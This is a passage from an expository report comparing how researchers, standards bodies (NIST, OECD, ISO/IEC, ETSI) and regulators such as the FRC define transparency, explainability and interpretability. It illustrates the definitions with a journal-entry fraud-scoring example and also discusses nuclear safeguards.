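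Krishnan also argues that people usually want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as justifying decisions or avoiding discrimination, and that there may be other ways to achieve those aims. Calling the lack of interpretability "the problem" therefore treats one possible solution as the goal. She recommends discussing the goals themselves where possible.

She also doubts that knowing how a model works would justify its output. In a research summary also titled *Against Interpretability*, Pedeferri (2021) quotes her comparing this to asking someone why they gave an answer and hearing about their neurons firing. The reply may be accurate, but it does not show whether the answer was good.

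Krishnan's advice works well for part of the audit example. If the firm wants to catch several kinds of fraud, it can test the tool with planted examples of each kind, much as Gronewald and colleagues did. Those tests would show that Model N misses entries whose only warning sign is an after-hours posting, and nobody would have to interpret the network. If the firm had demanded interpretability, it might have rejected a useful tool or accepted an interpretable one with worse blind spots.

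Some medical experts have set similar priorities. Innani and colleagues describe a panel of 37 experts, convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology, that considered AI tools for detecting biomarkers. The panel rated performance, generalisability and the quality of the reference data as essential, and explainability as recommended. Innani and colleagues themselves don't think explainability is always necessary, but they value it for early adoption, serious clinical decisions and regulatory review.

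Doshi-Velez and Kim had in effect answered Krishnan's paper three years before it appeared. They argue that people need interpretability when they cannot fully specify what they want from a system. Tests can check only for problems that somebody has thought of, and nobody can list every way a complex system might fail or every form of unfairness it might have picked up from its data.

Lipton describes a case that supports this. A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk. In the data they died less often, because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care could have denied those patients the treatment that had kept them alive. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would probably have confirmed the pattern, whereas a doctor who could see how the model treated asthma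 would have had reason to question it.

The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. Krishnan says only that people should restate their aims "where possible". Doshi-Velez and Kim accept that research on fairness and privacy advanced without interpretability once researchers had formal definitions, and that systems such as postcode sorting don't need explanations. A hospital can write a test for the asthma problem after someone has noticed it, so reading the model is most useful before then, when nobody knows which test to write.

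In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) offer a theory of interpretability and argue that neural networks are explainable. A precise theory makes it harder to maintain Krishnan's charge that the concept is empty. But the 2026 glossaries show that researchers have not settled on one definition, so a buyer who asks for interpretability without defining it still faces the practical problem she described.

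Other philosophers share her focus on aims but draw different conclusions. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medical AI matters to the extent that it might make a model unreliable in new settings or harm the decisions clinicians make with it. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) argue in *All you need is…. justification* that an algorithm better serves fairness, trust and the ability to contest decisions when it helps people understand why its decision is correct.

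Justification has its own weakness. As Miller defines it, a justification explains why a decision is good, but may not describe how anyone reached it. Lipton warns that talk of "leadership" or "originality" in university admissions has often disguised racial or gender discrimination. Comparing outcomes across groups, as Krishnan would recommend, could reveal such a pattern but would not necessarily show what decided one applicant's case.

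Rudin's work on bail raises a further difficulty for Krishnan. Judges have to combine a COMPAS score with facts about the case, including the seriousness of the current crime, which COMPAS does not count. A judge who does not know this may assume that the score already includes it. Publishing the list of inputs would prevent that mistake without making the model interpretable. The judge would still have to decide how much a serious charge should change the estimated risk, and Rudin argues that this is very difficult with a black box, however well it performed in tests.

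## How do standards and official frameworks define them?

Official bodies, like researchers, disagree about what these words mean, so a buyer can rely on an official definition only if the supplier and the inspector use the same one. *Explainability in AI Policies* (Nannini, Balayn and Smith, 2023) reviewed EU, US and UK policy documents from 2018 onwards. It reports that the AI standards community had no consensus on what explainability or interpretability means, including what type of explanation the words call for, what it is for and who should receive it. It also warns that ambiguous terms leave a lot to the discretion of whoever provides the explanation. Standards bodies have since published three more documents on the subject, all in 2025.

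### The definitions side by side

The best-known definitions come from NIST, the US government's standards agency. In its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), transparency concerns "what happened", explainability concerns "how" the system made a decision, and interpretability concerns "why" it made that decision and what the decision means to the user. NIST's *Taxonomy of AI Risk* (2021), an earlier discussion draft, worded all three definitions differently.

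The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a set of AI principles. One of them, *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, covers both terms but does not separately define interpretability.

ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations, write AI standards through a joint committee. Their basic AI vocabulary is ISO/IEC 22989 (2022). Two documents from 2025 build on it: *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (ISO/IEC TS 6254) and *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (ISO/IEC 12792). ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, also published *Explicability and transparency of AI processing* (TS 104 224) in 2025.

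| Document | Transparency | Explainability | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, October 2021 draft | How much information is available to someone judging the system | How the user perceives the model to work, such as what output to expect from an input | How far the user can tell whether the model serves its function, and what its output implies for their decisions |
| NIST, AI RMF 1.0 (2023) | "What happened": information about the system and its outputs is available to people who interact with it | "How": a representation of the mechanisms behind the system's operation | "Why": what the output means, given the system's purpose |
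| OECD, Principle 1.3 | People know when AI is in use and can understand how developers build, train and run it | People affected by an outcome can understand how the system arrived at it | No separate definition |
| ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) | Relevant stakeholders get appropriate information about the system from someone who communicates it | The system can express the important factors behind its results in a way humans can understand | No separate definition |
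| ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) | The March 2025 draft repeats ISO/IEC 22989 | A given audience can comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour | The March 2025 draft defines only "intrinsic interpretability": the model's structure or content shows its decision process intelligibly |
| ISO/IEC 12792 (2025) | Stakeholders receive relevant information about the system | Not its subject | Not its subject |
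| ETSI TS 104 224 (2025) | An action is open to inspection and has no hidden properties | Under the name "explicability": people can account for an action or understand it | No separate definition |

### NIST's three questions

Suppose the entry-scoring tool runs on Model N, the neural network, and an auditor puts NIST's 2023 questions to it about the entry that scored 70:

- **What happened?** The tool gave the entry a score of 70 and flagged it, because the developers had set the threshold at 32.
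- **How?** In effect, the network starts at 10, adds 10 for the late posting and 20 for the unusual value, and then adds 30 more because both are present.
- **Why, and what does it mean?** The tool exists to pick out entries that someone should check, and 70 is well above the threshold. It does not mean a 70% chance of fraud.

A good user manual could provide the third answer even if nobody could follow the network's calculation. Model N could therefore be interpretable in NIST's sense but not under the working definition used so far, which requires that a person be able to follow the model itself. That definition is closer to what NIST calls explainability.

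In October 2021 NIST described explainability as "the user's perception of how the model works" and saw a risk if people inferred the model's operation incorrectly. An auditor who mistakes SHAP's shares for Model N's scoring rules makes this error. A tester using the 2021 wording could catch it by asking auditors to predict scores. The 2023 wording requires a representation of the mechanism, so a supplier could argue that an accurate technical diagram is enough, even if no auditor understood it.

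NIST's 2021 draft also used transparency in two ways. The overview grouped it with how people perceive AI systems and described it as whether a system's output is enough to evaluate compliance. Later, the draft listed it among guiding principles such as fairness and accountability, and defined it as the availability of information about training data, model structure, intended use and past decisions. An inspector could not judge compliance from the journal tool's output, a list of flags and scores, but might be able to from the wider records.

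According to the same draft, transparency guarantees neither explainability nor interpretability, because a user may lack the technical knowledge to understand a fully disclosed model, and a lot of disclosure can overload people. Judgements about values, such as whether a system is safe enough, require interpretability as well as disclosure. NIST called interpretability the "glue" between those judgements and the information people receive.

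About a month before that draft, NIST (2021) published a report on four principles for explainable AI. It proposed that explainable systems give evidence or reasons for both their outcomes and their processes. A reason for the score of 70 concerns an outcome, while a description of how the network calculates concerns a process. The 2023 framework uses different terms for these two kinds of explanation.

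Writers who borrow NIST's questions can also change their meaning. A legal article published by JD Supra uses NIST's "what happened" to define transparency, but its example is a user finding out what caused an AI system to hallucinate (produce a false statement), which fits NIST's "how" or "why" better.

NIST is now revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, none of which concerns these three terms. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which US agencies now use as a name for AI in general. The draft keeps the four functions of the 2023 edition (govern, map, measure and manage). Version 1.0 remains the latest final edition. A contract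 that cites "the NIST definition" should give the version number, since NIST has already changed its wording once.

Industry regulators add their own vocabularies. The US bank regulator OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for judging how banks use AI, including for fraud detection, with a lexicon in an appendix. One of the framework's 16 components has "transparency" in its title, but none has "explainability" or "interpretability". The FRC has its own definition for audit tools. A company that sells the same fraud detector to banks and audit firms may therefore have to describe it differently to each.

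### How much openness does transparency require?

As written, ETSI's definition is the strictest, because it allows no hidden properties. The OECD acknowledges that transparency "carries multiple meanings" and starts with the much easier step of telling people that AI is in use. It also wants people to understand how developers build and operate a system, but it does not generally expect suppliers to disclose source code or share proprietary datasets. These may be trade secrets, and the OECD thinks they may be too technical to help anyone understand an outcome.

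Suppose the tool runs on Model P and the supplier keeps the points table secret. If the supplier told customers which features the tool uses, what its limitations are and, in general terms, how it reaches a score, it could reasonably call the tool transparent under the OECD's principle. The tool would not be transparent under ETSI's definition, because the table is a hidden property. But ETSI adds in a note that it does not intend transparency requirements to affect intellectual property protections, so the supplier could cite that note and keep the whole table secret.

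The other definitions of transparency differ over who has to act. Under NIST's 2023 framework, it depends on whether information is available. Under ISO/IEC 22989, it depends on whether someone communicates the information, and ISO/IEC 12792 refers to stakeholders who "receive" it. Suppose the supplier posts its test results on a customer website, including results showing that Model N misses entries with only the after-hours feature, but nobody at the audit firm opens the page. The tool is probably transparent by NIST's wording but not by that of ISO/IEC 12792, since the firm has received nothing. Under ISO/IEC 22989, the answer depends on whether posting a file counts as communicating it. The choice of verb could determine who is to blame when the audit team never learns about the blind spot.

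The ISO/IEC 22989 definition also limits suppliers' disclosure to "appropriate" information, and a note warns that inappropriate disclosure can violate security, privacy or confidentiality. ETSI has an annex on threats that arise from openness, including model extraction, in which an outsider copies a model.

Most of ISO/IEC 12792 classifies the information that someone might disclose about an AI system, which makes it more useful than its one-line definition suggests. It covers the system's social and environmental context, the system as a whole, each model and each dataset. An audit firm could copy headings such as functional limitations, precluded uses and configuration management into a request to a supplier. ISO/IEC says that such disclosures can help an auditor assess whether a system conforms to requirements. However, the taxonomy is meant to help organisations identify what their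 stakeholders need, so the firm would still have to choose the items that matter for journal testing.

ETSI points out that in computer science, a transparent process can also be one that functions "without the user being aware of its presence". A software engineer might write that "model updates are transparent to the audit team", meaning that the team will not notice them. An inspector would probably read this as a promise that the team can see every update. The difference is serious for an audit tool because two versions might score the same ledger differently.

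### Which word includes the others?

ETSI treats explicability as one element in achieving transparency, whereas ISO/IEC uses explainability as the umbrella term in TS 6254. ISO/IEC acknowledges "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field, which it attributes to the many communities involved. It aims to help organisations meet regulatory requirements, whatever regulators call them.

Using one broad term is a practical response to the confusion, but it can weaken a requirement. The methods in TS 6254 include readable models, analyses of a finished model, and empirical methods such as error analysis. If a regulator asked for an "interpretable" tool and meant one with a readable model, a supplier could consult TS 6254, choose an analysis like SHAP for Model N and believe it had complied. The broad term also has an advantage, because tests with planted anomalies could count as work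 on explainability, and they can expose blind spots that SHAP's shares do not show.

ETSI treats "explicability" and "explainability" as interchangeable but prefers the first because, it says, the second is not commonly accepted in UK English. It informally describes explicability as "show your working", and divides it into a static part and a run-time part. The static part consists largely of documentation, including the system's purpose, its data sources and who is liable for it. ISO/IEC 22989 lists data sources among the information that transparency can cover, so a supplier who documented them could report progress on explicability to one customer and on transparency to another.

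In 2019, a European Commission expert group used "explicability" for a broader principle. According to Nannini and colleagues, the group tied it to transparency and wanted people to be able to understand and challenge an AI system's decisions, which meant knowing the system's capabilities and purpose, and how and why it processed its outputs. Citing "explicability" instead of "explainability" therefore does not settle what a supplier must provide.

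ISO/IEC's own definitions of explainability also differ slightly. ISO/IEC 22989 requires the system to express the important factors behind its results. TS 6254 requires it to enable "a given human audience" to comprehend the reasons for its behaviour, and a note adds that this can include enabling people to interpret the system as well as producing explanations. Suppose Model P shows only a score, but the audit team has the points table. Model P is explainable under TS 6254, because the team can work out the reasons from the table. It is doubtful whether Model P is explainable under ISO/IEC 22989, because it has not expressed any factors.

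By contrast, SHAP's output for Model N names the two factors that mattered, which seems to be enough for ISO/IEC 22989. It is much less certain that the output lets auditors comprehend the reasons, since it does not show how those factors interact.

### From rationale to interpretation

TS 6254 also tries to define what a reason is. The chain of definitions that follows is from ISO/IEC's draft of March 2025. The published edition of September 2025 defines explainability in the same words and cites "behaviour" as entry 3.22, its number in the draft, so the list may have changed little. Anyone putting these definitions into a contract should still check them against the published edition.

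The chain is easier to follow with the flagged entry and Model N in mind:

1. **Decision process.** This is the set of steps and criteria by which the system chooses among possible outcomes. Here the outcomes are to flag the entry or leave it alone.
2. **Cause.** A cause is any circumstance that can lead to a decision. It can be the value of one factor, such as a late posting time, or an interaction between factors.
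3. **Rationale.** A rationale is the information on which the system bases its decisions. For one flag, it identifies one or more causes that affected the decision process: "The entry was posted late and had an unusual value, and the combination raised its score."
4. **Justification.** A justification is information sufficient to choose a decision, with no assumption about what affected the system: "The person who posted this entry had already left the company."
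5. **Explanation.** Someone, or the system, expresses a rationale or a justification in a way that humans can understand.
6. **Interpretation.** A person understands a rationale or a justification, either from an explanation or by observing the system directly. An auditor who reads Model P's table reaches an interpretation without anyone explaining anything to her.

The most important difference here is between a rationale and a justification. The tool in the example uses only posting time and value. It has no access to personnel records, so the poster's departure cannot have led to the flag, although the departure is still an excellent reason to investigate the entry.

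Suppose the supplier adds a language model that searches the company's records and writes a short comment beside every flag. The comment about the former employee would count as an explanation under the draft, which allows an explanation to express either a rationale or a justification. An auditor could easily conclude from it that the tool checks for postings by people who have left. If another former employee posted a normal-looking amount at midday, the tool would give the posting a score of 10 and not flag it, which might reassure the auditor.

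A contract that requires "an explanation for every flag" in ISO/IEC's sense therefore does not guarantee information about the tool's own reasoning. According to the draft, explainability helps people identify the causes of an incorrect decision and make sure a system decided for the right reasons, but only a rationale can do either. The buyer should ask for the rationale by name if the inspector needs to know what the tool did. If the audit team mostly wants to know whether an entry deserves attention, a good justification may be more useful, as long as it is labeled as one.

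A true rationale can still mislead, because it needs to give only one cause. "The entry was posted after hours" would be a true rationale for Model N's flag, although the late posting alone would have given a score of only 20. An auditor who relied on this rationale would expect flags on the 400 entries in the earlier ledger that had only a late posting time, but Model N flags none of them. ISO/IEC covers part of this problem with another term, behavioural accuracy, which concerns how well the outcomes people expect from an explanation match the system's actual decisions.

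The draft has "interpretability" in its title but no entry for the word on its own. It defines interpretation, which happens when a person understands something, and intrinsic interpretability, which is a property of a model. A model has this property if its structure or content presents its criteria and decision process intelligibly. According to a note, access alone is not enough, and millions of parameters do not usually qualify. This definition is close to the working sense of interpretability but far from NIST's, which concerns what an output means.

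### Two kinds of black box

The ISO/IEC draft gives the two meanings of "black box" separate names. In a "closed box", a program can obtain only the outputs, while an "opaque box" lacks intrinsic interpretability. The draft also lists "black box" as an alternative name for both, so that term is still ambiguous.

| | Not opaque | Opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Not closed | Model P with its points table published | Model N with everything published |
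| Closed | Model P with its points table secret | Model N available only through an online service |

Under the draft, a closed-box system can still provide explanations, because its outputs include any extra information it returns to explain a decision. An online service could therefore return SHAP values with each score and remain a closed box. The customer could not inspect the model to check those values, but could run test entries through the service.

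A supplier who says "our tool is not a black box" may therefore mean only that customers can download the model. Model P's supplier may call it a black box because the company keeps the model's table secret, even though an auditor could learn that table in a minute.

### When "how" and "why" change places

Other institutions assign NIST's questions to different terms, so the questions are not a reliable way to remember the definitions. In a 2025 white paper for the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre, Ramachandram and colleagues swap "how" and "why". The Alan Turing Institute puts both questions under interpretability.

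| Source | Word that answers "how" | Word that answers "why" |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, AI RMF 1.0 | Explainability | Interpretability |
| Ramachandram and colleagues | Interpretability | Explainability |
| Alan Turing Institute | Interpretability | Interpretability |

Suppose a supplier that follows NIST's definitions sells Model N to an audit firm. Its manual describes what the scores mean and when to follow them up, but the supplier refuses to describe how the network works. On the firm's approval form, it truthfully answers "yes" for interpretability and "no" for explainability. If the firm reverses the two definitions, it would conclude that the supplier describes how the network works but not what the scores mean.

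An inspector who follows the white paper later reads the form. She takes it to mean that specialists can understand the model's internal workings but that the tool gives no reasons for individual flags. She assumes that the firm's own experts read the model before they approved it, so she does not ask whether anyone tested entries with only the after-hours feature. Nobody has read the model or run that test, and midnight postings of ordinary amounts continue to pass without a flag.

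A different mistake occurs when the supplier follows the white paper and the inspector follows NIST. The supplier answers "Explainability: yes" because the tool attaches SHAP's shares to every flag. The inspector expects explainability to show how the system works, so she mistakes the shares for the scoring rules. She then expects the tool to flag every late posting, as Model P would, but the firm is using Model N, which does not flag them all.

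In both versions the supplier answered truthfully and the inspector used a published definition. If the word had been undefined, she might have asked what the supplier meant, but she believed it had an official meaning and so had no reason to ask.

Swapping the labels would not fully reconcile the documents, because they use "why" differently. For NIST, "why" also includes what an output means for the user, given the system's purpose. In the white paper, it means the reasons behind one decision. SHAP's shares could provide those reasons, but an auditor might still not know whether 70 is a high score.

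People also use "how" and "why" loosely in ordinary English. The OECD defines explainability as helping affected people understand "how" a system arrived at an outcome, but one method it suggests is to explain why similar-looking circumstances led to a different outcome. With Model P, "How did this entry get 70?" and "Why did this entry get 70?" have the same answer, the sum from the points table. A supplier who tried the questions on such a simple model could reasonably conclude that it did not matter which question word went with which term.

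## What do inspectors and auditors need?

The confusion over "how" and "why" arises when an inspector has only a one-word answer on a form. She can avoid most of it by asking about the work instead. When a conclusion rests partly on an AI tool, she must establish that the tool suited the task, that someone checked its output, and that another person could retrace the steps from the evidence to the conclusion.

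Suppose an audit team ran the entry-scoring tool with Model N on the ledger from the earlier example. The tool flagged the 10 entries with both warning signs, the team cleared them all, and the partner accepted that the journals showed no sign of fraud.

Whether the tool suited the task depends on the kind of fraud the team was worried about. If the team suspected somebody of posting ordinary amounts at midnight, Model N was the wrong choice, however well the tool explained its ten flags.

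The team can start checking the output by comparing the ten flagged entries with invoices and approvals. The inspector should also ask what anyone did about the 480 entries that had one warning sign but were not flagged. The firm might have tested the tool with planted frauds before approving it, or the team might have sampled the unflagged entries. If nobody did either, the partner's conclusion covers much less of the ledger than it seems to.

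To retrace the conclusion, the inspector needs the ledger data, the version of the tool, the threshold of 32, the list of flags and the team's reasons for clearing each one. She may not get the same result if she reruns the tool. Generative AI is probabilistic, so nobody can guarantee its exact output every time, as Konrad Bukowski-Kruszyna of the audit firm RSM UK notes in *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), an article from the English chartered accountants' institute, ICAEW. If the tool is generative, she has to work from the saved output and the documents behind it.

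In the US, the accountants' institute AICPA gives part of this job to the partner who leads the audit. According to *AICPA issues AI guidance for financial statement auditors* (Umesh, 2026), partners should understand the AI tools their teams use, confirm that the firm has approved them and make sure staff use them appropriately.

### Explainability without the inner workings

An inspector can establish all of this without following the network's arithmetic, and the UK regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), does not expect her to. Its June 2025 guidance, *AI in audit*, defines explainability as how far people can understand a tool's behaviour or decisions, and contrasts this with understanding "the inner mechanics and processing of the model". For neural networks, the guidance accepts approximate or post hoc explanations of how inputs influence outputs.

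The FRC's definition is nearly the reverse of NIST's 2023 definition. The technical diagram that might meet NIST's definition would do little to meet the FRC's, while SHAP's shares for a flagged entry would fit the FRC's much better.

The FRC's example of testing journals shows the reasoning behind its definition most clearly. In it, a firm considers two kinds of model. The first is an unsupervised model, which needs no training beforehand, so the firm uses data only to test and calibrate it. The model applies statistical techniques that adapt to each ledger and picks out entries that are unusual compared with the rest.

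The second is a neural network that learns the patterns in a company's current and past transactions and looks for departures from them. The firm retrains it for each company and keeps nothing from the previous one. The FRC also has the firm freeze the network before live use, which presumably means that each company's copy stops learning after training. To retrace a flag, an inspector would therefore need to know which trained copy produced it, as well as the software version.

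The firm sets the same standard of explainability for both models. The audit team should be able to see which features of a transaction did most to make it look unusual. For the neural network, the firm has to add a technique such as SHAP to meet this standard. The standard is based on the team's need to design follow-up work around those features, so how the model calculates doesn't matter much.

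Rudin would probably object that the firm should first have looked for a readable model. The FRC wants the firm to record why its choice of model is appropriate, but does not ask it to show that a simpler model would have performed worse.

The definition also joins "behaviour" and "decisions" with "or", so a firm can call a tool explainable when people can understand only one of them. For example, SHAP's shares help an auditor understand one decision by Model N but can mislead her about how it behaves on other entries.

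The firm in the example supplements explanations with fixed rules that run alongside the AI model. The model flags what is unusual within one ledger, so it can miss something wrong that happens all the time. If a bookkeeper posts to an improper account every week, those postings become part of the normal pattern. One of the fixed rules therefore picks out combinations of accounts that the firm's technical team considers unusual. The firm's specialists had to find this gap by thinking about what the model was built to detect, because no explanation of a flagged entry would have exposed it.

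Its method also requires the audit team to work out why it was reasonable for the model to call each high-risk item unusual, and to watch for signs that the tool is systematically wrong on this particular audit. The team in the example found the wrongly described journals this way. The auditor has to do more than read a list of features, because she must compare the reason with what she knows about the company.

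### What the firm records and what the team files

The FRC divides the record between the firm's central files and the file for each audit. It presents this as guidance rather than new rules, and still judges firms only against the auditing and quality management standards.

| Subject | Central record | Audit file | If another company supplies the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the tool does, why the firm uses it and the broad type of technology | A short description, and how the tool helped to assess risk or gather evidence | The firm keeps the same record |
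| Fit with the task | Criteria for using the tool | How the audit met the criteria, including how the team made sure the data was complete and accurate | The firm keeps the same central record |
| Development | Data sources, choice of model, training and version history | Version used and any changes the team made | The full history may be unavailable, but the firm should know which versions the supplier supports and how it handles updates |
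| Reliability | Governance, and the main steps in certification, including tests | Evidence that the firm approved the tool | The firm may rely on independent assurance |
| Explainability | How the design makes the tool appropriately explainable | No separate entry | The firm judges from whatever information it can get |
| Use of the output | Training material on reading outputs and resisting automation bias | How the output informed a judgement or further work | The supplier or the firm may write the training material |

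Automation bias is people's tendency to believe a machine's output too readily. The more widely a firm uses a tool, the more of the record the FRC expects it to keep centrally. If one team adapted a tool for one audit, the FRC expects more detail on that audit's file.

A firm can record some details centrally instead of in each audit file. If the audit software allows only the latest approved version of a tool, the firm may document that control centrally and leave the version number off the audit file. An inspector would then have to work out which version the team used from the date of the work and the central version history. This works if the history is accurate. It is harder when an outside supplier's tool changes continuously and has no version numbers. The firm then has to document how it makes sure the tool stays appropriate.

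Explainability is also the weakest part of the record for a tool bought from a supplier. The FRC lets a firm rely on independent assurance that such a tool works as intended, but the firm has to judge the tool's explainability itself, from incomplete information. It could get some of the missing information by running chosen entries through the tool.

According to the FRC, an audit team that uses a language model to research a company's business environment while assessing risk may well be justified in documenting less about the tool if it checks all the outputs against the sources the tool cites. The checks make it less relevant that AI was involved.

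This is sensible for what the tool reports. If it finds that the retailer closed 12 shops and cites the company's announcement, the auditor can check the announcement without knowing how the model found or worded the fact. But if the tool overlooked a lawsuit by the retailer's main supplier, every statement in its summary could pass the check and the auditor would still have an incomplete picture of the risks. A team that wants to rely on the lighter record should therefore have another way to notice what the tool left out, such as its own knowledge of the company or a separate search.

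### The 2026 guidance and appropriate confidence

The FRC followed this in March 2026 with *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance*, written for the central teams that build tools for audit firms. Agentic systems can pursue a goal over several steps with some freedom to decide how. The word "explainability" does not appear in the document. Its central idea is that a firm should obtain "appropriate confidence" in the quality of a tool's output, at a level that depends on how auditors will use that output.

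The FRC distinguishes a bad output from a good output that somebody misuses. A tool might correctly find the leases in a set of contracts and summarise those sections. An auditor who took the result for a summary of the whole contracts could miss an obligation that the company should have recorded in its accounts. The firm's method could also breach auditing standards even when the output is good and the auditor uses it as instructed, for example because the firm overestimates how much the output proves.

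Confidence in the output comes from design, certification, staff training and human review, and more of one can make up for less of another. A firm can design a tool that makes the language model cite a numbered passage for each statement. It can then certify the tool for a particular use by testing it on ordinary cases, unusual cases and known weaknesses. The FRC recommends testing diverse cases because the opacity of these tools makes it hard to predict where they will perform badly.

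Training covers when the tool works, how to read its output and its tendency to sound confident when it is wrong. The person who reviews the output must be competent enough to spot errors, and may have to form an independent view first. For instance, someone reviewing an AI-generated list of risks might identify risks using her own judgement, then compare the two lists.

The two examples in the guidance combine these differently. Auditors who use the tool that summarises board minutes must also read the minutes themselves, so the firm can certify the tool even if it makes more mistakes than would otherwise be acceptable. The firm considered whether a more complex system might let auditors skip the reading, but was not sure that current models could be consistent enough.

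The other tool picks out revenue contracts for testing, and nobody reviews its classifications one by one. A language model first extracts content that may indicate risk. Some indicators are clear-cut, such as a refund clause or a contract longer than a set limit. Others need evaluation, such as whether control of the goods passes to the customer over time. A separate component adds up a risk score, and auditors test every contract that scores above a threshold. The model can also refer doubtful points to a person.

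The final score works much like Model P's points table, because it comes from weights that the firm's specialists chose and can inspect. But the evaluations that feed into it come from a language model whose workings nobody can follow. The firm therefore has to test the two parts separately. It calculates whether particular combinations of indicators would pass the threshold, then runs contracts through the language model and checks whether it extracts and evaluates the content correctly.

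A hypothetical example shows why both tests matter. Suppose 100 contracts carry a serious risk of misstated revenue. With perfect extraction and evaluation, the indicators and threshold would catch 90 of them. If the language model's errors cause the tool to lose a tenth of those, 81 will reach the auditors. An explanation of one selected contract would not reveal the 10 that the indicators miss or the 9 lost through the language model's errors.

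Explanations are still useful in this example because they show the auditor which indicators led to each selection, so she can match her tests to the risk in that contract. Without them, she might spend her time confirming the price of a contract that the tool had selected for its refund clause. Elsewhere, the FRC suggests building tools that explain their outputs, to guard against misinterpretation. The explanation could include the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), with references to the information it considered.

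The references are more useful to an inspector than the written reasoning, because she can open a cited clause and check whether it supports the output. The written reasoning may not describe how the system produced the answer.

The 2025 definition also still applies. In both examples, the rest of the firm's documentation follows the earlier guidance, including a record of how the tool is appropriately explainable. But the emphasis has changed. In 2025 firms had to design and document explainability, whereas in the 2026 guidance explained outputs are one of several ways to stop auditors from misreading a tool.

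Practitioners have found gaps in the FRC's guidance. Daniel Clark, who chairs ICAEW's technology faculty board, told ICAEW he was disappointed that the material on automation bias was "buried in just a single paragraph". The guidance does mention the problem in several places, but rarely for more than a sentence. Clark also said that most AI tools now used in audit are features that vendors have added to existing products, and he wanted more help with what to ask those vendors. If he is right, auditors will usually be working with bought-in tools that have incomplete records. Ian Pay, ICAEW's head of data analytics and tech, adds that smaller firms don't have the teams of specialists the guidance assumes.

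### Surveillance footage and open sources

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with volume. In 2025, the IAEA maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It acquired 556 such images in 2017, according to *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024). The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) describes a rising workload and continuing budget constraints.

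AI helps inspectors decide where to look. *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System* (Thomas, Pollack and colleagues, 2024) describes an IAEA system for following spent fuel in surveillance images. The agency also has a tool that continuously collects open-source material from the web for analysts to review and tag. Parada and colleagues report that the agency has prototyped models that rank new documents by relevance and sort them by the part of the nuclear fuel cycle they concern.

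These inspectors mostly need practical information. A footage reviewer has to know which camera and which minutes to watch, and whether the tool works for that installation, but can judge unaided whether the machine in the picture is moving a fuel container. An analyst with a report about a new facility needs to know who published it, whether it is genuine and what else supports it. Specialists validate open-source information before the IAEA combines it with other evidence.

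The agency's 2025 workshop summary likewise concludes that rigorous validation is crucial because AI decisions may not always be fully explainable. It also recommends that the IAEA develop its own benchmarks for satellite imagery, since a model that performs well on ordinary pictures may do badly under safeguards conditions. The summary collects ideas from a workshop and does not bind inspectors.

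Euratom's video tool went through this kind of validation. Its models train quickly on limited data, then developers and inspectors test them at length. The Joint Research Centre says the result ensures "complete reliability, transparency and full human oversight". It doesn't say what it means by transparency, or what inspectors can learn about why the tool did not flag an event.

Human oversight is weakest at that point. In *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues tested how people respond when a tool makes mistakes. Participants looked for a properly formed letter T among similar shapes, sometimes with boxes that supposedly marked the targets. The researchers simulated the tool, so they could control how often it was wrong.

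Without help, participants were right 79% of the time. The simulated tool improved their results even when it was right only half the time. But the more accurate the tool was, the less likely participants were to notice its remaining mistakes. They found it fairly easy to reject a box around the wrong shape. But when the tool failed to mark a real target, they had to search the whole image themselves, and they often missed more than half of those targets.

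The researchers ran a second task with photographs of cooling towers and a tool that was right 80% of the time. Novices did worse when the tool gave a wrong answer than when they had no tool, but experts from Sandia National Laboratories did not. The experts' result is encouraging for inspectors, but there were only a few experts, and most participants in the study were online workers. Gastelum and colleagues expect that inspectors may behave more like novices when they face unfamiliar equipment.

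They recommend setting tools to miss fewer targets, even if they raise more false alarms, because people are better at correcting false alarms than missed targets. This conflicts with the aim of reducing 700 events to 11. An inspector who receives 40 events will waste time on some of them, but she may see one that a stricter setting would have hidden.

### Why an accused state may want more

Unlike the users discussed so far, a company or state that receives an AI tool's output does not decide what it means. Audited companies may want to know what an auditor's tool found, and in November 2026 the FRC published guidance on telling them. *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence* (Umesh, 2026) reports the FRC's warning that sharing such insights with management can threaten an auditor's independence, especially if the work behind them was not part of the audit. An inspector may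 therefore need to see why a team ran a tool and who received the results.

Suppose a model compares satellite images and reports that a state has built an undeclared nuclear facility. An essay in Global Security Review's *Navigating the AI and Nuclear Nexus* (2026) argues that the safeguards system could face a crisis of political legitimacy if nobody could explain how the AI reached its result. The essay adds that states have been reluctant to let the IAEA use black-box algorithms or open-source data, but it cites no case in which a state has contested an AI finding.

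Even if the model has a good test record, the IAEA needs evidence about the specific site before it can accuse a state. Suppose the model examines 10,000 sites, of which 5 have undeclared facilities. It finds all 5 and wrongly flags 1% of the others, which is about 100 sites. The model classifies about 99% of sites correctly, but only 5 of its 105 flags are correct, so any accused state could truthfully reply that a flag is wrong 95% of the time.

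Much of what the state wants is ordinary evidence: the images, their dates, what changed between them and why the change looks nuclear. If independent experts can see a building typical of nuclear sites in the images and other sources support the finding, it matters little how the model found it. Similarly, a high score from a model gives an auditor a reason to investigate a journal entry, but the auditor needs evidence such as a missing invoice to support a finding of fraud.

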